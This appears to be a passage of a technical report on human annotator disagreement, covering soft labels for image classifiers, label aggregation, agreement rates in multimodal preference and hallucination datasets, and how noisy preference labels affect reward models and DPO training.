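| Asking for probabilities | About 6 in Collins's study | People were 60% sure on average |
| Dawid–Skene | At least 3 | There is a 60% chance that this is the one true answer |

The model needs at least three annotators because two provide fewer independent proportions than it has unknowns. For a yes/no question, two annotators' answers give three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: two error rates for each annotator and the share of images for which "yes" is true. With three annotators, there are seven proportions and seven unknowns.

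In practice, the number of answers from each person matters more. With ten categories, the full model has 90 error rates for each annotator, but each CIFAR-10H participant labeled only 200 images. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, there would be 999,000 rates per person. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), the full model often overfits small datasets, treating chance patterns in the sample as real differences between people. A simpler version uses a single accuracy for each annotator.

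Estimating judges' reliability works well when their errors are independent. In simulations of such judges, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that learned weights beat a simple majority vote whenever the judges differed in quality. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested the Dawid–Skene method on AI judges whose errors were strongly correlated. The method was right on 70.7% of the items in one dataset, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. On the other three datasets, it ranged from 0.1 points worse than the majority to 0.8 points better.

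The independence assumption is hard to defend for images. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that, under the model, an annotator's answer depends on an item only through its true category. This implies that a blurred husky behind a fence is no harder to recognize than a husky in a studio portrait. But most of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H falls on about 30% of the pictures, so real annotators tend to err on the same ones. The model also allows each item only one true category, although a teddy bear can defensibly be labeled as a bear or as not a bear.

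### What the experiments found

Peterson and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, using image classifiers that are now outdated. They trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, 9,000 at a time, using either the official labels or the vote shares. They then tested the networks on the 50,000 images normally used for training. Every network did better on every test set when trained on vote shares. Average accuracy on the 50,000 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a test set less similar to the training images, where an ibex counted as a deer and a zebra as a horse, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%.

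Training on human labels also made the networks somewhat harder to fool with small, calculated changes to the pixels, but it didn't provide real protection. The team took networks already trained on the 50,000 images and trained them further with either official or human labels. Under a single-step attack, average accuracy was about 21% with official labels and 25% with human ones, and five of the eight networks did better with the human labels. A stronger attack, repeated over many steps, reduced accuracy to 0% with official labels and 1% with human ones.

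Pavlovic and colleagues object that such comparisons mix two effects. Collecting votes shows how people are divided, but it can also correct a wrong official label. To separate the effects, they had 480 people relabel samples from two sets of digits, with about six people per image. One was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The other consisted of synthetic digits that a model had made by blending two digits, with labels that also came from a model. The team trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most accurate network:

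| | MNIST, people agreed | MNIST, people divided | Synthetic, people agreed | Synthetic, people divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New majority label instead of the original | −0.4 | −0.2 | +14.8 | +4.4 |
| Soft label instead of the new majority | +1.6 | +2.9 | +4.0 | +4.4 |

The majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST images but a third of the synthetic ones, which explains the large gain from relabeling the synthetic images. Some of the smaller gains on MNIST are within the normal variation between training runs. In CIFAR-10H, the majority answer differs from the original label for only 0.8% of images, so corrected labels probably account for little of Peterson's gain.

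The effect on confidence is much clearer. On the MNIST images that people disagreed on, the same network's KL divergence from the human answers was 2.21 with original labels, 1.66 with majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. The network was also less confident on images where more annotators had answered "unsure" at least once, with a correlation of −0.70 after training on soft labels and −0.47 after training on majority labels. Six careful answers per image were enough for this, so 51 votes aren't needed, at least for digits.

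In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on harder pictures. They took 1,103 CIFAR-10H images spread across the levels of disagreement and trained a small classifier on features from an existing vision model. Accuracy was 78.5% with hard labels and 78.1% with soft ones, a difference well within chance. Soft labels reduced KL divergence by 32%, from 0.596 to 0.406. The paper reports 32% as the average reduction over three datasets, but its results imply reductions of only 13% and 16% on the two text datasets, which would make the average about 20%.

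This measure favors soft labels because soft-label training minimizes the distance to human vote shares, and the test measures that same distance on new images. The improvement shows that human doubt is predictable from the image, but not that vote shares are the right thing to predict.

### Human doubt or mere softening?

Label smoothing is a cheap alternative that needs no annotators beyond the one who gave the original label. The developer takes a small probability β away from the labeled category and spreads it evenly over all K categories:

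smoothed label = (1 − β) × hard label + β/K

With β = 0.05 and ten categories, a picture labeled "deer" gets a probability of 0.955 for deer and 0.005 for each of the others. Ship and dog are then equally likely, although a person would find dog more plausible.

An experiment by Collins and colleagues shows how far such crude softening can go. They changed the labels of 900 images, most of them hard, and kept the official labels on the remaining 6,100 training images. They then tested the models on 3,000 other CIFAR-10H images. Lower is better in every column:

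| Labels for the 900 images | Loss on human answers | Calibration error | Loss after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 2.03 | 0.277 | 15.5 |
| Equal probability for all ten categories | 1.60 | 0.203 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10H vote shares | 1.33 | 0.201 | 8.8 |
| Six people's probabilities | 1.37 | 0.203 | 8.9 |

Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For example, a model that is 80% confident should be right 80% of the time. Labels with equal probabilities contain no information about what is in the picture, yet they improved loss by about 60% as much as the human votes did, and calibration by nearly as much. For these hard images, most of the benefit seems to have come from keeping the model from learning to be certain. The information in the human votes accounts for the rest of the improvement in loss.

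In another comparison, the team drew one person's answer at a time during training. Ordinary label smoothing gave better calibration than either kind of human label (0.175, compared with 0.184 and 0.194) and a lower loss after an attack. Its loss on human answers was higher, at 1.37 compared with 1.28 and 1.29. The error margins overlap in most of these comparisons, so the safest reading is that smoothing does about as well and costs far less. Smoothing fell further behind in loss on 100 images that the team had relabeled itself, most of which the CIFAR-10H voters had disagreed about.

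Peterson's team also averaged the votes within each category, so that every cat picture got the same soft label. A model trained on this label can learn that cats resemble dogs in general, but not that one particular cat does. VGG and PyramidNet, two of the eight networks, illustrate the result. When the test was to match the votes on new images, each image's own votes worked best, with a loss of 0.34 for VGG and 0.28 for PyramidNet, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for the category averages. But on a newer collection of 2,000 photographs with ordinary hard labels, the category averages did about as well, with losses of 0.51 for VGG and 0.32 for PyramidNet, compared with 0.49 and 0.35 for each image's own votes. A developer who only wants sensible confidence on new photographs may therefore need far fewer votes than one who wants to predict which pictures will divide people.

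Developers can also take soft labels from another model. Peterson's team averaged the predictions of all eight networks, trained on hard labels, and the average matched human votes better than any single network. Its loss was 0.41, still clearly worse than the 0.28 and 0.34 that the two networks above reached after training on the votes. There is stronger reason for caution in Pavlovic's study, which used synthetic digits. On images that divided people, a network trained on model-generated labels matched those labels 88% of the time but matched the human majority only 56% of the time. After training on human soft labels, it matched the majority 65% of the time. Much better models now exist than the one that labeled those digits, so this is evidence against that labeling method, not against model-generated labels in general.

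### When disagreement is information

Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, their distribution of answers is "the correct learning target, not a noisy estimate of it". The Dawid–Skene model assumes instead that every image has one true answer and that all disagreement is error. Which view fits depends on why people disagree, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

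The simplest cause of disagreement is carelessness. Suppose everyone can see that a picture shows a husky, but people click at random 10% of the time. With ten categories, "husky" gets 90% + 1% = 91% of the votes and every other category gets 1%. Label smoothing with β = 0.1 produces exactly the same label. Collecting careless answers is therefore an expensive way to smooth labels. A model trained on them may well look better calibrated than one trained on hard labels, so this improvement is poor evidence that the disagreement contained information.

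Random clicks can be distinguished from real doubt because they are spread evenly across all images and categories, while real doubt is concentrated on particular images and plausible alternatives, such as wolf and husky. Showing people the same image again also helps separate the two. When Collins and colleagues repeated images, only about 7% of people changed their most probable label, yet about 16% of first choices on these mostly hard images differed from the official label. Many of those differences were therefore probably stable judgments rather than slips, although some people may have remembered their earlier answer.

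Vote shares can also hide doubt. If every judge thinks a picture is 51% likely to show a cat, all of them will vote for "cat" and the vote will be unanimous. Asking judges for probabilities instead of a single label avoids this.

No method of collecting or combining votes corrects errors that annotators share. The snake labeled "Saharan horned viper", for example, is really a sidewinder. If eight out of ten non-experts make this mistake on every sidewinder, a model that fits their votes perfectly will assign 80% probability to "viper" each time. Its KL divergence from the votes will be zero, even though its top answer is wrong for every snake. The calibration measure in Collins's study counts the annotators' most common answer as correct, so by that measure the model would even appear underconfident, because it assigns only 80% probability to an answer that always counts as right.

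The soft label is still better than the alternatives here. It gives the right answer a probability of 20%, while a hard label gives it none. Weighting by reliability also does worse than the soft label if it treats the voters as independent and 80% accurate. The odds for "viper" are then 4⁸/4² = 4,096 to 1, so an error that 80% of people make gets a probability of almost 100%. If all ten people make the mistake, every method gives the wrong answer a probability of 100% or close to it.

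Pavlovic and colleagues describe a milder case, in which someone meant to write a 7 but most readers see a 1. The votes are the right target for predicting how people will read the digit, but the wrong one for recovering what the writer meant, say on a check. The same distinction applies to objects. Singh's argument holds for whether a teddy bear is a "bear", since there may be nothing to know beyond how people use the word, but a snake's species doesn't depend on how people vote.

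### From pictures to preference pairs

The same idea applies when judges compare two answers about an image. If six of ten judges prefer answer 1, a developer can record a win for answer 1 or a soft preference label of 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that scores the answers r₁ and r₂ predicts that a judge will prefer the first with probability

σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

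With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so training on that pair alone would push the scores apart without limit. With a label of 0.6, the best gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, at which the reward model predicts a 60% preference. Majority voting discards this split, but ten separate records, with six wins and four losses, preserve it and give the same average loss as the soft label.

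*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested soft labels in direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Let h measure how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, compared with the starting model, and let p be the soft label. The study compared three losses:

- Ordinary DPO with hard labels: −log σ(h)
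- Soft cross-entropy: −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h)
- Geometric averaging: −log σ((2p − 1)h)

Training starts with h at 0. At that point, with the same settings, a 60–40 pair produces a gradient one fifth as large under either soft method as under ordinary DPO. With soft cross-entropy, the gradient falls to zero when the model's implied preference reaches 60%, and it reverses if the preference rises further. With geometric averaging, the gradient keeps the same direction but is weak, and a 50–50 pair produces no gradient.

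The researchers trained a language model on about 60,000 pairs of plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see a movie. A larger model supplied the soft labels and later compared the trained models' plans with its own. Ordinary DPO won 83.2% of these comparisons, soft cross-entropy 76.0% and geometric averaging 85.5%. Against GPT-4's plans, their win rates were 66.2%, 35.7% and 72.4%, respectively. Soft cross-entropy also did worse than ordinary DPO in most of the study's conversation tests, though the gaps were small.

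Yet soft cross-entropy was the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the AI rater would prefer. The study's explanation is that a model can predict preferences well without writing good answers. A model can accurately reproduce a 60–40 split even if its most probable answer, the one it writes, is mediocre. This suggests that plain soft labels suit a reward model, which is used to predict preferences, better than they suit DPO, although the experiment did not compare separate reward models.

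The evidence is also limited because all the tasks were text and the labels came from one AI rater's probabilities. A rater being 60% sure is not the same as ten people splitting six to four. The same rater also chose the winners, so a method that fit its preferences would score well even if people didn't share them. The study leaves training on actual human votes to future work.

Soft labels also favour the majority's answer when it is wrong. Six of ten judges might prefer the better-written description of the desk, even though it includes an invented cup of coffee. Recording 0.6 instead of a win trains the model less strongly towards the hallucination, but the description with the cup still gets the higher score.

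## How far people agree when they compare answers about an image

A reward model learns from thousands of pairs like the two descriptions of the desk, each labelled with the one somebody preferred. In most studies of such judgments, two people agree 70% to 85% of the time, compared with at least 90% for the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10H. People probably agree less about answers than about objects, but the individual figures are hard to compare because they depend heavily on what the researchers asked and which answers they kept.

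### How developers collect preferences

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected preferences for LLaVA-RLHF, which they call the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. They took 10,000 conversations about images that they had kept out of the model's earlier training and had the model generate alternative versions of each last answer, with some randomness. Crowd workers then chose between two answers, which cost 30 cents per comparison and $3,000 in total.

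On the form, workers first judged which answer had fewer hallucinations, given the image. If they called that a tie, they then judged which answer was more helpful or less incorrect. Any difference in hallucination therefore outweighs any difference in helpfulness, so the description of the desk with the invented cup of coffee should lose, however well written it is.

If both answers hallucinate, workers should choose the one that does so to a lesser extent, but the rule doesn't cover how to compare hallucinations, so they have to decide for themselves whether, for example, two wrong colors are worse than one invented person. The reward model's training data also don't show whether an answer won for truthfulness or helpfulness, because they contain only the image, the conversation, the two answers and the winner. Sun and colleagues write that they were considering a separate reward model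 for honesty.

### Why two descriptions are harder to judge than one object

A judge comparing two descriptions of an image has to check every claim in both, rather than make a single decision as when labeling an object. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) had people check descriptions from ten models sentence by sentence. One of the weaker models, released in 2023, averaged 8.8 sentences per image, and 27% of them contained an error. A judge comparing two of its descriptions would have to read about 18 sentences, four or five of them wrong. GPT-5 averaged 4.5 sentences per image and got 6.5% of them wrong, so two of its descriptions would usually contain at most one wrong sentence. However, the errors of stronger models also tend to be subtler.

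Errors in both answers make the comparison much less reliable. Suppose a judge notices each error with a probability of 70%, never objects to a true statement, and prefers the answer in which they noticed fewer errors:

| | No errors against one | Two errors against three |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the better answer | 70% | 58% |
| Judge sees no difference | 30% | 30% |
| Judge prefers the worse answer | 0% | 12% |

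Two such judges who both pick a winner will always agree on the first kind of pair but on only 72% of the second, even though their eyesight and care are the same in both cases.

Even a judge who found every error would need a rule for weighing errors against omissions. Under Sun's instructions, "this is a photo of a person" is better than a detailed portrait that gets the color of one button wrong. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) uses the same sentence as an example of a bad answer. Its annotators had to treat such a generic description as inadequate because it omits so much, and to ignore small errors. Two judges could therefore choose opposite winners even if each followed their own instructions perfectly.

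### Limiting judges to major errors

Multimodal RewardBench contains 5,211 pairs of answers for testing reward models and other automatic judges. The researchers describe it as annotated by experts, but people compared the two answers in only 1,277 pairs. These involve detailed descriptions of photographs and open-ended requests, such as writing a fairy tale based on a painting. For another 1,144 pairs, on mathematics and academic subjects, experts checked the reasoning in an answer that had reached the right result. The remaining 2,790 take the correct answer from existing datasets, so any mistakes in those datasets carry over.

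Three annotators judged each of the 1,277 pairs, marking whether each answer was correct and then which was better, with ties allowed. The project paid its annotators $250 an hour. Sun's team spent 30 cents on a comparison, which at that rate would pay for about four seconds of an annotator's time.

Agreement was low at first, even among these well-paid annotators. In the pilot rounds, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Some had flagged details that the picture didn't clearly show, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to cover only major errors and omissions, all three agreed 75% of the time.

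These rates imply a level of accuracy if the judges' errors are independent. With three judges who are each right with probability a, the rate of unanimous answers to a yes/no question is

U = a³ + (1 − a)³ = 1 − 3a(1 − a)

and solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(1 − 4(1 − U)/3)) / 2

The implied accuracy is about 85% before the change and 91% after it. The formula allows only "yes" and "no" answers, although the final instructions also offered "I don't know". If the errors are correlated at 0.4, the same unanimity rates imply an accuracy of only 68% before the change and 83% after it.

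The new instructions made the task easier, so the increase doesn't show that the annotators got better at seeing errors. An answer that calls the water oil can now count as correct. That may be sensible in a test of overall quality, but "correct" answers can still contain small hallucinations. Some of the extra agreement could also be due to chance. Three people who each marked 90% of answers correct at random would all agree 73% of the time. We don't know what share of answers the annotators called correct, so we can't tell how much of the 75% agreement exceeds chance.

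Yasunaga and colleagues report that "non-disagreement" about which answer is better rose from 63% to 75%, but they don't define the term precisely. It may mean that no two of the three annotators chose opposite winners. People choosing at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would achieve that 56% of the time, so on this reading the annotators did better than chance, though not by a wide margin. The term can hardly mean that at least two annotators gave the same answer, since random choice would achieve that 78% of the time, which is higher than either reported figure.

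The researchers then discarded every pair on which the three annotators all gave different answers or the majority called a tie. They don't say how many pairs this removed. If three of the judges in the table above compared a description containing two errors with one containing three, they would produce no winner for about a third of the pairs. Among the remaining pairs, the majority would be right 94% of the time, even though each judge picks the better description in only 58% of all pairs. Someone who sees only the remaining pairs can't tell how often the judges were unsure.

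Removing unclear pairs is reasonable for a test, because there is little to learn from marking a reward model wrong on a pair where people can't tell which answer is better. The score then measures the model's accuracy only on pairs that people could settle, which is probably higher than its accuracy on pairs in general.

### Whether there is a hallucination, what kind and where

The most detailed measurements of agreement come from SHEEP, the dataset that includes the French answer about a black sheep. Mickus and colleagues collected 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Each language had 11 or 12 annotators, mostly university students, who were native or advanced speakers and were paid about €15 an hour. Three of them marked the hallucinated words in each answer. Although they did not compare answers, their agreement is relevant because a judge has to find the hallucinations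 in two answers before deciding which is more truthful.

The images and questions were harder than usual. Some images showed oddities such as three-legged cats, and some questions assumed things that were not in the picture. The researchers drew 9,200 answers at random from the output of five models and chose another 9,200 with the help of a model used to find particular kinds of hallucination. The last 1,600 began as 400 answers written by people who deliberately included one kind of mistake. The team translated each of these into the other three languages by machine and corrected the translations by hand.

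The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each group of answers:

| | Random model answers | Answers chosen by a model | Answers written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a hallucination? | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| What type is it? (all answers) | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| What type is it? (when all three see one) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The types of hallucination include inventing something, describing a real object wrongly, misreading text and miscounting. Even when all three annotators saw a hallucination, they often disagreed about its type. The team's charts show that annotators most often confused invention with wrong description. If a model calls a taxi a bus, one annotator might say it misdescribed the taxi and another that it invented a bus.

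For the first row, the researchers used a version of alpha that assumes chance agreement of 50%, because the three groups of answers contained very different shares of hallucinations. Two annotators' rate of agreement is then (1 + α)/2, which gives 70.5%, 73% and 78.5%. If the annotators' errors are independent, these rates imply individual accuracies of 82%, 84% and 88%. A standard kappa could be much lower than this alpha. If 70% of the verdicts on the random answers had been "no hallucination", the same 70.5% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, compared with an alpha of 0.41.

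Agreement on the exact words was lower still. The team divided the amount of text that both annotators had marked by the amount that at least one had marked. On the answers chosen by a model, the average was 0.42, or 0.31 if the overlap counted only when both had given the same type. A score of 0.42 is less bad than it sounds, because two people who mark passages of equal length and share 59% of each would get it. That much disagreement would still be a problem for a developer who wants to penalize a model for specific words.

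Agreement also varied between languages. For the models' answers, alpha on whether there was a hallucination was 0.50 in Chinese and 0.32 in French, a wider gap than between the random and human-written answers. The questions came from the same two datasets in every language, so the French annotators may have interpreted the task less consistently, or the models may have written French answers that were harder to judge. Different people worked on each language, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

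The human-written answers also provide some evidence about accuracy, because every one of them should contain a mistake. With three annotators and 78.5% agreement between pairs, the annotators must have split on about 32% of the answers. In each split, at least one annotator reported no hallucination in an answer that contained one. On average, annotators therefore missed or rejected at least 11% of the planted mistakes (a third of 32%), even though the writers were told to make them discoverable from the image alone. The true rate is higher if two or all three annotators missed some of the same mistakes. Some of these cases may be differences of opinion about whether the writer's "mistake" was wrong, and a few planted mistakes may have been lost in translation.

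### What review adds to voting

Saito and colleagues screened and monitored their annotators instead of relying on a simple majority. They gave five annotators a trial of 100 images and dropped those who did poorly. The others each judged 1,000 to 2,000 images, and the researchers checked the work about every 200 images and sent back batches that fell short. Annotators could label a sentence correct, incorrect or unknown, a scheme modeled on M-HalDetect, an earlier dataset of answers from a single model. "Unknown" covered objects too small to recognize and claims about things a picture can't show, such as a smell.

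The researchers reviewed a sentence themselves if one trusted annotator or any two annotators called it incorrect. This makes sense if people overlook errors more often than they imagine them. If three annotators each notice 70% of errors, 78% of errors will be noticed by a majority and 97% by at least one annotator. COCO's builders similarly counted an object as present if any of eight workers marked it, but they had a weaker check on false alarms.

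The researchers reviewed 539 labeled sentences from 100 images and found 97% of the labels correct. This is encouraging, and it is one of the few published accuracy checks for such data. However, the reviewers had already decided the ambiguous cases, so they were partly checking their own work and would probably repeat any misunderstanding. The dataset also leaves out sentences marked "unknown", which are the hardest to judge.

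Most of the sentences are correct, so labeling every one "correct" would match 84% of the dataset's final labels. At the dataset's average rate, about 87 of the 539 sentences would be labeled "incorrect". If the roughly 16 wrong labels were all overlooked errors, there would be 103 errors in total, and the labels would have missed 16% of them. The 97% figure is therefore compatible with a fairly high rate of missed hallucinations, although it doesn't show that the rate is high.

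### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, asked three annotators which of two model-generated images they preferred, given the prompt. All three judged the same 400 pairs without knowing which model had made which image. Two annotators agreed 83.8% of the time when neither chose a tie. With ties included as a third answer, agreement was 75.6% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.49.

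Developers of text-only assistants have reported agreement of 63% to 73% on which of two answers is better. The published figures do not support the conclusion that people judge pictures more reliably than text, or that the students who worked on SHEEP were less careful than the experts who worked on Multimodal RewardBench.

Several of these figures are close to 75%, but they measure different things. In Multimodal RewardBench, the figure is how often three people were unanimous about whether an answer was correct. In the study of generated images, it is how often two people agreed. For *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) asked members of the public which of two pairs of words or pictures was more alike. They report that a majority preferred the same option in 75.7% of the comparisons that more than one person judged, but an odd number of people choosing between two options always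 produces a majority. In the 161 comparisons with exactly two judges, the two agreed 52.8% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. Many of these questions have no right answer, so the low agreement isn't necessarily a failure.

Converting the figures to agreement between two judges removes this particular confusion:

| Question | Published figure | Two judges agree |
|---|---|---|
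| Does the answer have a major error? (Multimodal RewardBench) | 75% unanimous | 83% |
| Is there a hallucination? (SHEEP, random answers) | Alpha 0.41 | 70.5% |
| Is there a hallucination? (SHEEP, planted mistakes) | Alpha 0.57 | 78.5% |
| Which generated image is better? (ties count) | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Which generated image is better? (ties left out) | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Which text-only answer is better? | 63% to 73% | 63% to 73% |
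| Which two things are more alike? | Kappa 0.056 | 52.8% |

Even on this common scale, the rows aren't comparable. The two rows about generated images cover the same people and pictures, and they differ by eight points only because of how the researchers treated ties. Leaving out ties removes 8% to 16% of the pairs, depending on which two annotators are compared, and at least one of the two found each of those pairs too close to decide.

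Agreement also depends on which pairs people compare. A fifth of the prompts for generated images asked for colored shapes in exact numbers and positions, and one of the two models had trained on such tasks. That model won about nine in ten of those comparisons, so many of them were probably easy. In LLaVA-RLHF, both answers came from the same model, so they would tend to be alike in quality and style and harder to tell apart. In Multimodal RewardBench, each pair came from two models picked at random from six that differed widely in ability.

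Kappa doesn't solve the problem, because its value for preference data depends on how the answers are recorded, which is arbitrary. The kappa of 0.49 for generated images implies that chance would produce 52% agreement. Chance agreement is that high because the researchers recorded which model won, and the newly trained models won most of the time. If they had instead numbered the images in each pair at random and recorded whether the first or the second won, both answers would have been about equally common. If 7% of the answers were ties, chance agreement would then fall to about 44%, and the same choices would give a kappa of about 0.57.

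Comparisons within a single study are safer. The annotators for each language in SHEEP judged all three kinds of answer under the same instructions, so the rise from 0.41 to 0.57 shows that the planted mistakes were easier to agree on. Between studies, the number of judges, their training, the options on the form and the choice of material all change at once. A developer can raise the agreement rate without making the judges more accurate about what is in the picture, by dropping ties, pairing a strong model with a weak one, or telling judges to ignore small errors.

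### Do judges prefer longer and more confident answers?

Agreement could be high simply because people like the same long, fluent, confident descriptions, even when these contain errors. There are good reasons to suspect this, but little direct evidence.

Sun and colleagues noticed that models trained with RLHF often write longer answers, which they suggest users "might" favor. They say longer answers tend to bring more hallucinations, and they added a length penalty to the training. This observation about models doesn't show how often annotators chose the longer of two answers. The models may have grown wordier because annotators liked long answers, because the second question on the form rewarded helpful detail, or because the reward model, which the team found to be poor at spotting hallucinations, learned to score length instead.

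One of the paper's examples shows how an unsupported detail can seem helpful. The photograph was taken at an airport, and the reference answer quotes a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The original model said only that the photograph showed an airport. After RLHF, the model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that the sign gave the airport's name. The sign, as quoted, names only the city, and Houston has a second large airport. The researchers present the longer answer as more helpful. Under the SHEEP instructions, annotators should probably have marked the airport's name as a hallucination, because it is more specific than the image allows.

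A published example from Multimodal RewardBench is even weaker evidence for the same pattern. Annotators preferred a description of a bunch of carrots of about 150 words to one of about 100, but the prompt had asked for as much description as possible, so length was a legitimate reason to choose the longer one.

Even if judges were indifferent to truth, a preference for length would lead them to favor descriptions that are more likely to contain errors, because each added sentence may be wrong. At GPT-5's error rate of 6.5% per sentence, and assuming errors are independent, a four-sentence description has a 24% chance of containing at least one error, and an eight-sentence description has a 42% chance. These figures somewhat overstate the risk for very long descriptions, because Saito and colleagues found that errors were most common in the second to fourth sentences and became rarer after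 the sixth, where models often write general closing remarks.

In the same study, Llama 4, a language model, estimated how probable each sentence was when paired with an unrelated image, so that the picture could give little help. It rated the false sentences as more probable than the true ones. The false statements in these descriptions may therefore sound more like what people usually write about pictures. Human readers could well find them more believable too, but this experiment measured only the language model.

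A fairly simple experiment could settle the question about length. Researchers would take an accurate description and make two longer versions, one with an extra true sentence and one with an extra false sentence of the same length and style. Judges would then compare each version with the original. If they chose the false version about as often as the true one, they would be rewarding length and missing the error. The planted mistakes in SHEEP would nearly suit this experiment, but its annotators saw each answer on its own, so their verdicts don't show which answer they would have preferred.

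## What judging errors do to a reward model

Two people comparing answers about an image disagree on roughly 15% to 30% of pairs, so a large preference dataset is bound to contain many choices that are wrong or arbitrary. The harm depends more on whether judges make the same mistakes than on how many they make. If judges err at random and are usually right, a reward model still ranks answers in the right order, but with smaller gaps between their scores. If most judges overlook the same kind of mistake, the reward model learns to favor answers that contain it, and training on its scores can make the mistake much more common.

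### From choices to scores

If a reward model scores two answers r₁ and r₂, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a judge will prefer the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). This probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance.

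Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable. Sun and colleagues used the standard loss for LLaVA-RLHF, which for one pair is

L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the judge's choice 2.2 above the other answer, the loss is 0.11. If it scores the judge's choice 2.2 below, the loss is 2.30, and training corrects the model much more strongly. When judges prefer the first answer with probability p, the average loss is lowest when the model scores that answer log(p / (1 − p)) above the second.

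Most pairs have only one label, so in practice p is a share across many similar pairs, such as all those where one description adds an object that isn't in the image.

### Random errors

Suppose that judges who made no slips would prefer the truthful description with probability p, and that slips reverse a fraction e of all recorded choices, regardless of the pair. The truthful description then wins a share of

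p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the recorded share is 0.74. The reward model learns a gap of 1.05 instead of 2.2, but the truthful description still scores higher. The order stays the same because the recorded share minus ½ equals (1 − 2e)(p − ½), which has the same sign as p − ½ whenever e is below ½.

Errors at a rate of 20% shrink large gaps more than small ones:

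| True preference | True score gap | Recorded preference | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Even a unanimous preference would produce a reward gap of only 1.39, so the reward model penalizes a gross hallucination only slightly more than a moderate one.

The next stage of training uses these gaps. Developers reward the vision-language model for high scores and penalize it for moving away from its starting point. In the standard formulation, the ideal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds of the truthful answer by 9, and a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by only 2.8. A smaller β can compensate for the gaps being smaller overall,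 but not for some gaps shrinking more than others.

More data also helps. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) study a model trained on preferences that are randomly flipped at some rate, using a loss that corrects for the flips. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove an upper bound on how far this model can fall short of the best one. The bound is proportional to 1/((1 − 2e)√n), where e is the fraction of labels flipped and n is the number of pairs. Compared with having no flipped labels, keeping the same bound takes 2.8 times as many pairs when 20% are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are flipped.

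### Correcting for a known error rate

The corrected loss, called robust DPO, works for a separate reward model too. Let L be the ordinary loss on the recorded preference and L′ the loss on the same pair with the winner and loser swapped. Then

L(robust) = [(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

When 20% of recorded preferences are wrong (e = 0.2), the corrected loss is 1.33L − 0.33L′, where L is the loss on the recorded preference and L′ is the loss on its reverse. Let A be the loss on the true preference and B the loss on the reverse of the true preference. The corrected loss is 1.33A − 0.33B when the record is right, which happens 80% of the time, and 1.33B − 0.33A when it is wrong. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is exactly A, so the errors cancel over many pairs.

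The correction requires knowing the flip rate e, which can't be determined from preference labels alone. A recorded share of 74% fits a true preference of 74% with no errors, 80% with e = 0.1, or 90% with e = 0.2. It also fits a true preference of 10% with e = 0.8, so a developer has to assume that judges are right more often than wrong. At e = ½ the labels are random, and the formula divides by zero.

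Chowdhury and colleagues treat e as known in their theory. They suggest tuning it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. If the same judges labeled that data, it will contain the same kinds of error.

Correcting for label errors repairs only part of the damage, even when the exact error rate is known. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on a text-only language model by flipping a known share of labels. Each resulting model was compared with one trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean the flips did no harm. Ordinary DPO won 45.9% of comparisons with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. Averaged over the flip rates, ordinary DPO won 40.7% and robust DPO, which corrects the training loss for the flip rate, won 45.3%, recovering about half of the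 drop from 50%. One likely reason is that the corrected loss is right only on average. On any single pair, it keeps falling as training pushes the two answers apart, and only similar pairs with the opposite label counteract this.

Real judges also don't have a single error rate. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) criticize robust losses for typically assuming one, and instead estimate whether each pair is correctly labeled, flipped or a tie. If the preference the model has learned so far strongly contradicts a label, their method treats the label as probably flipped. This is a sensible way to find isolated mistakes. But if most judges make the same error, the model will have learned it from the other pairs, and the wrong labels will look correct.

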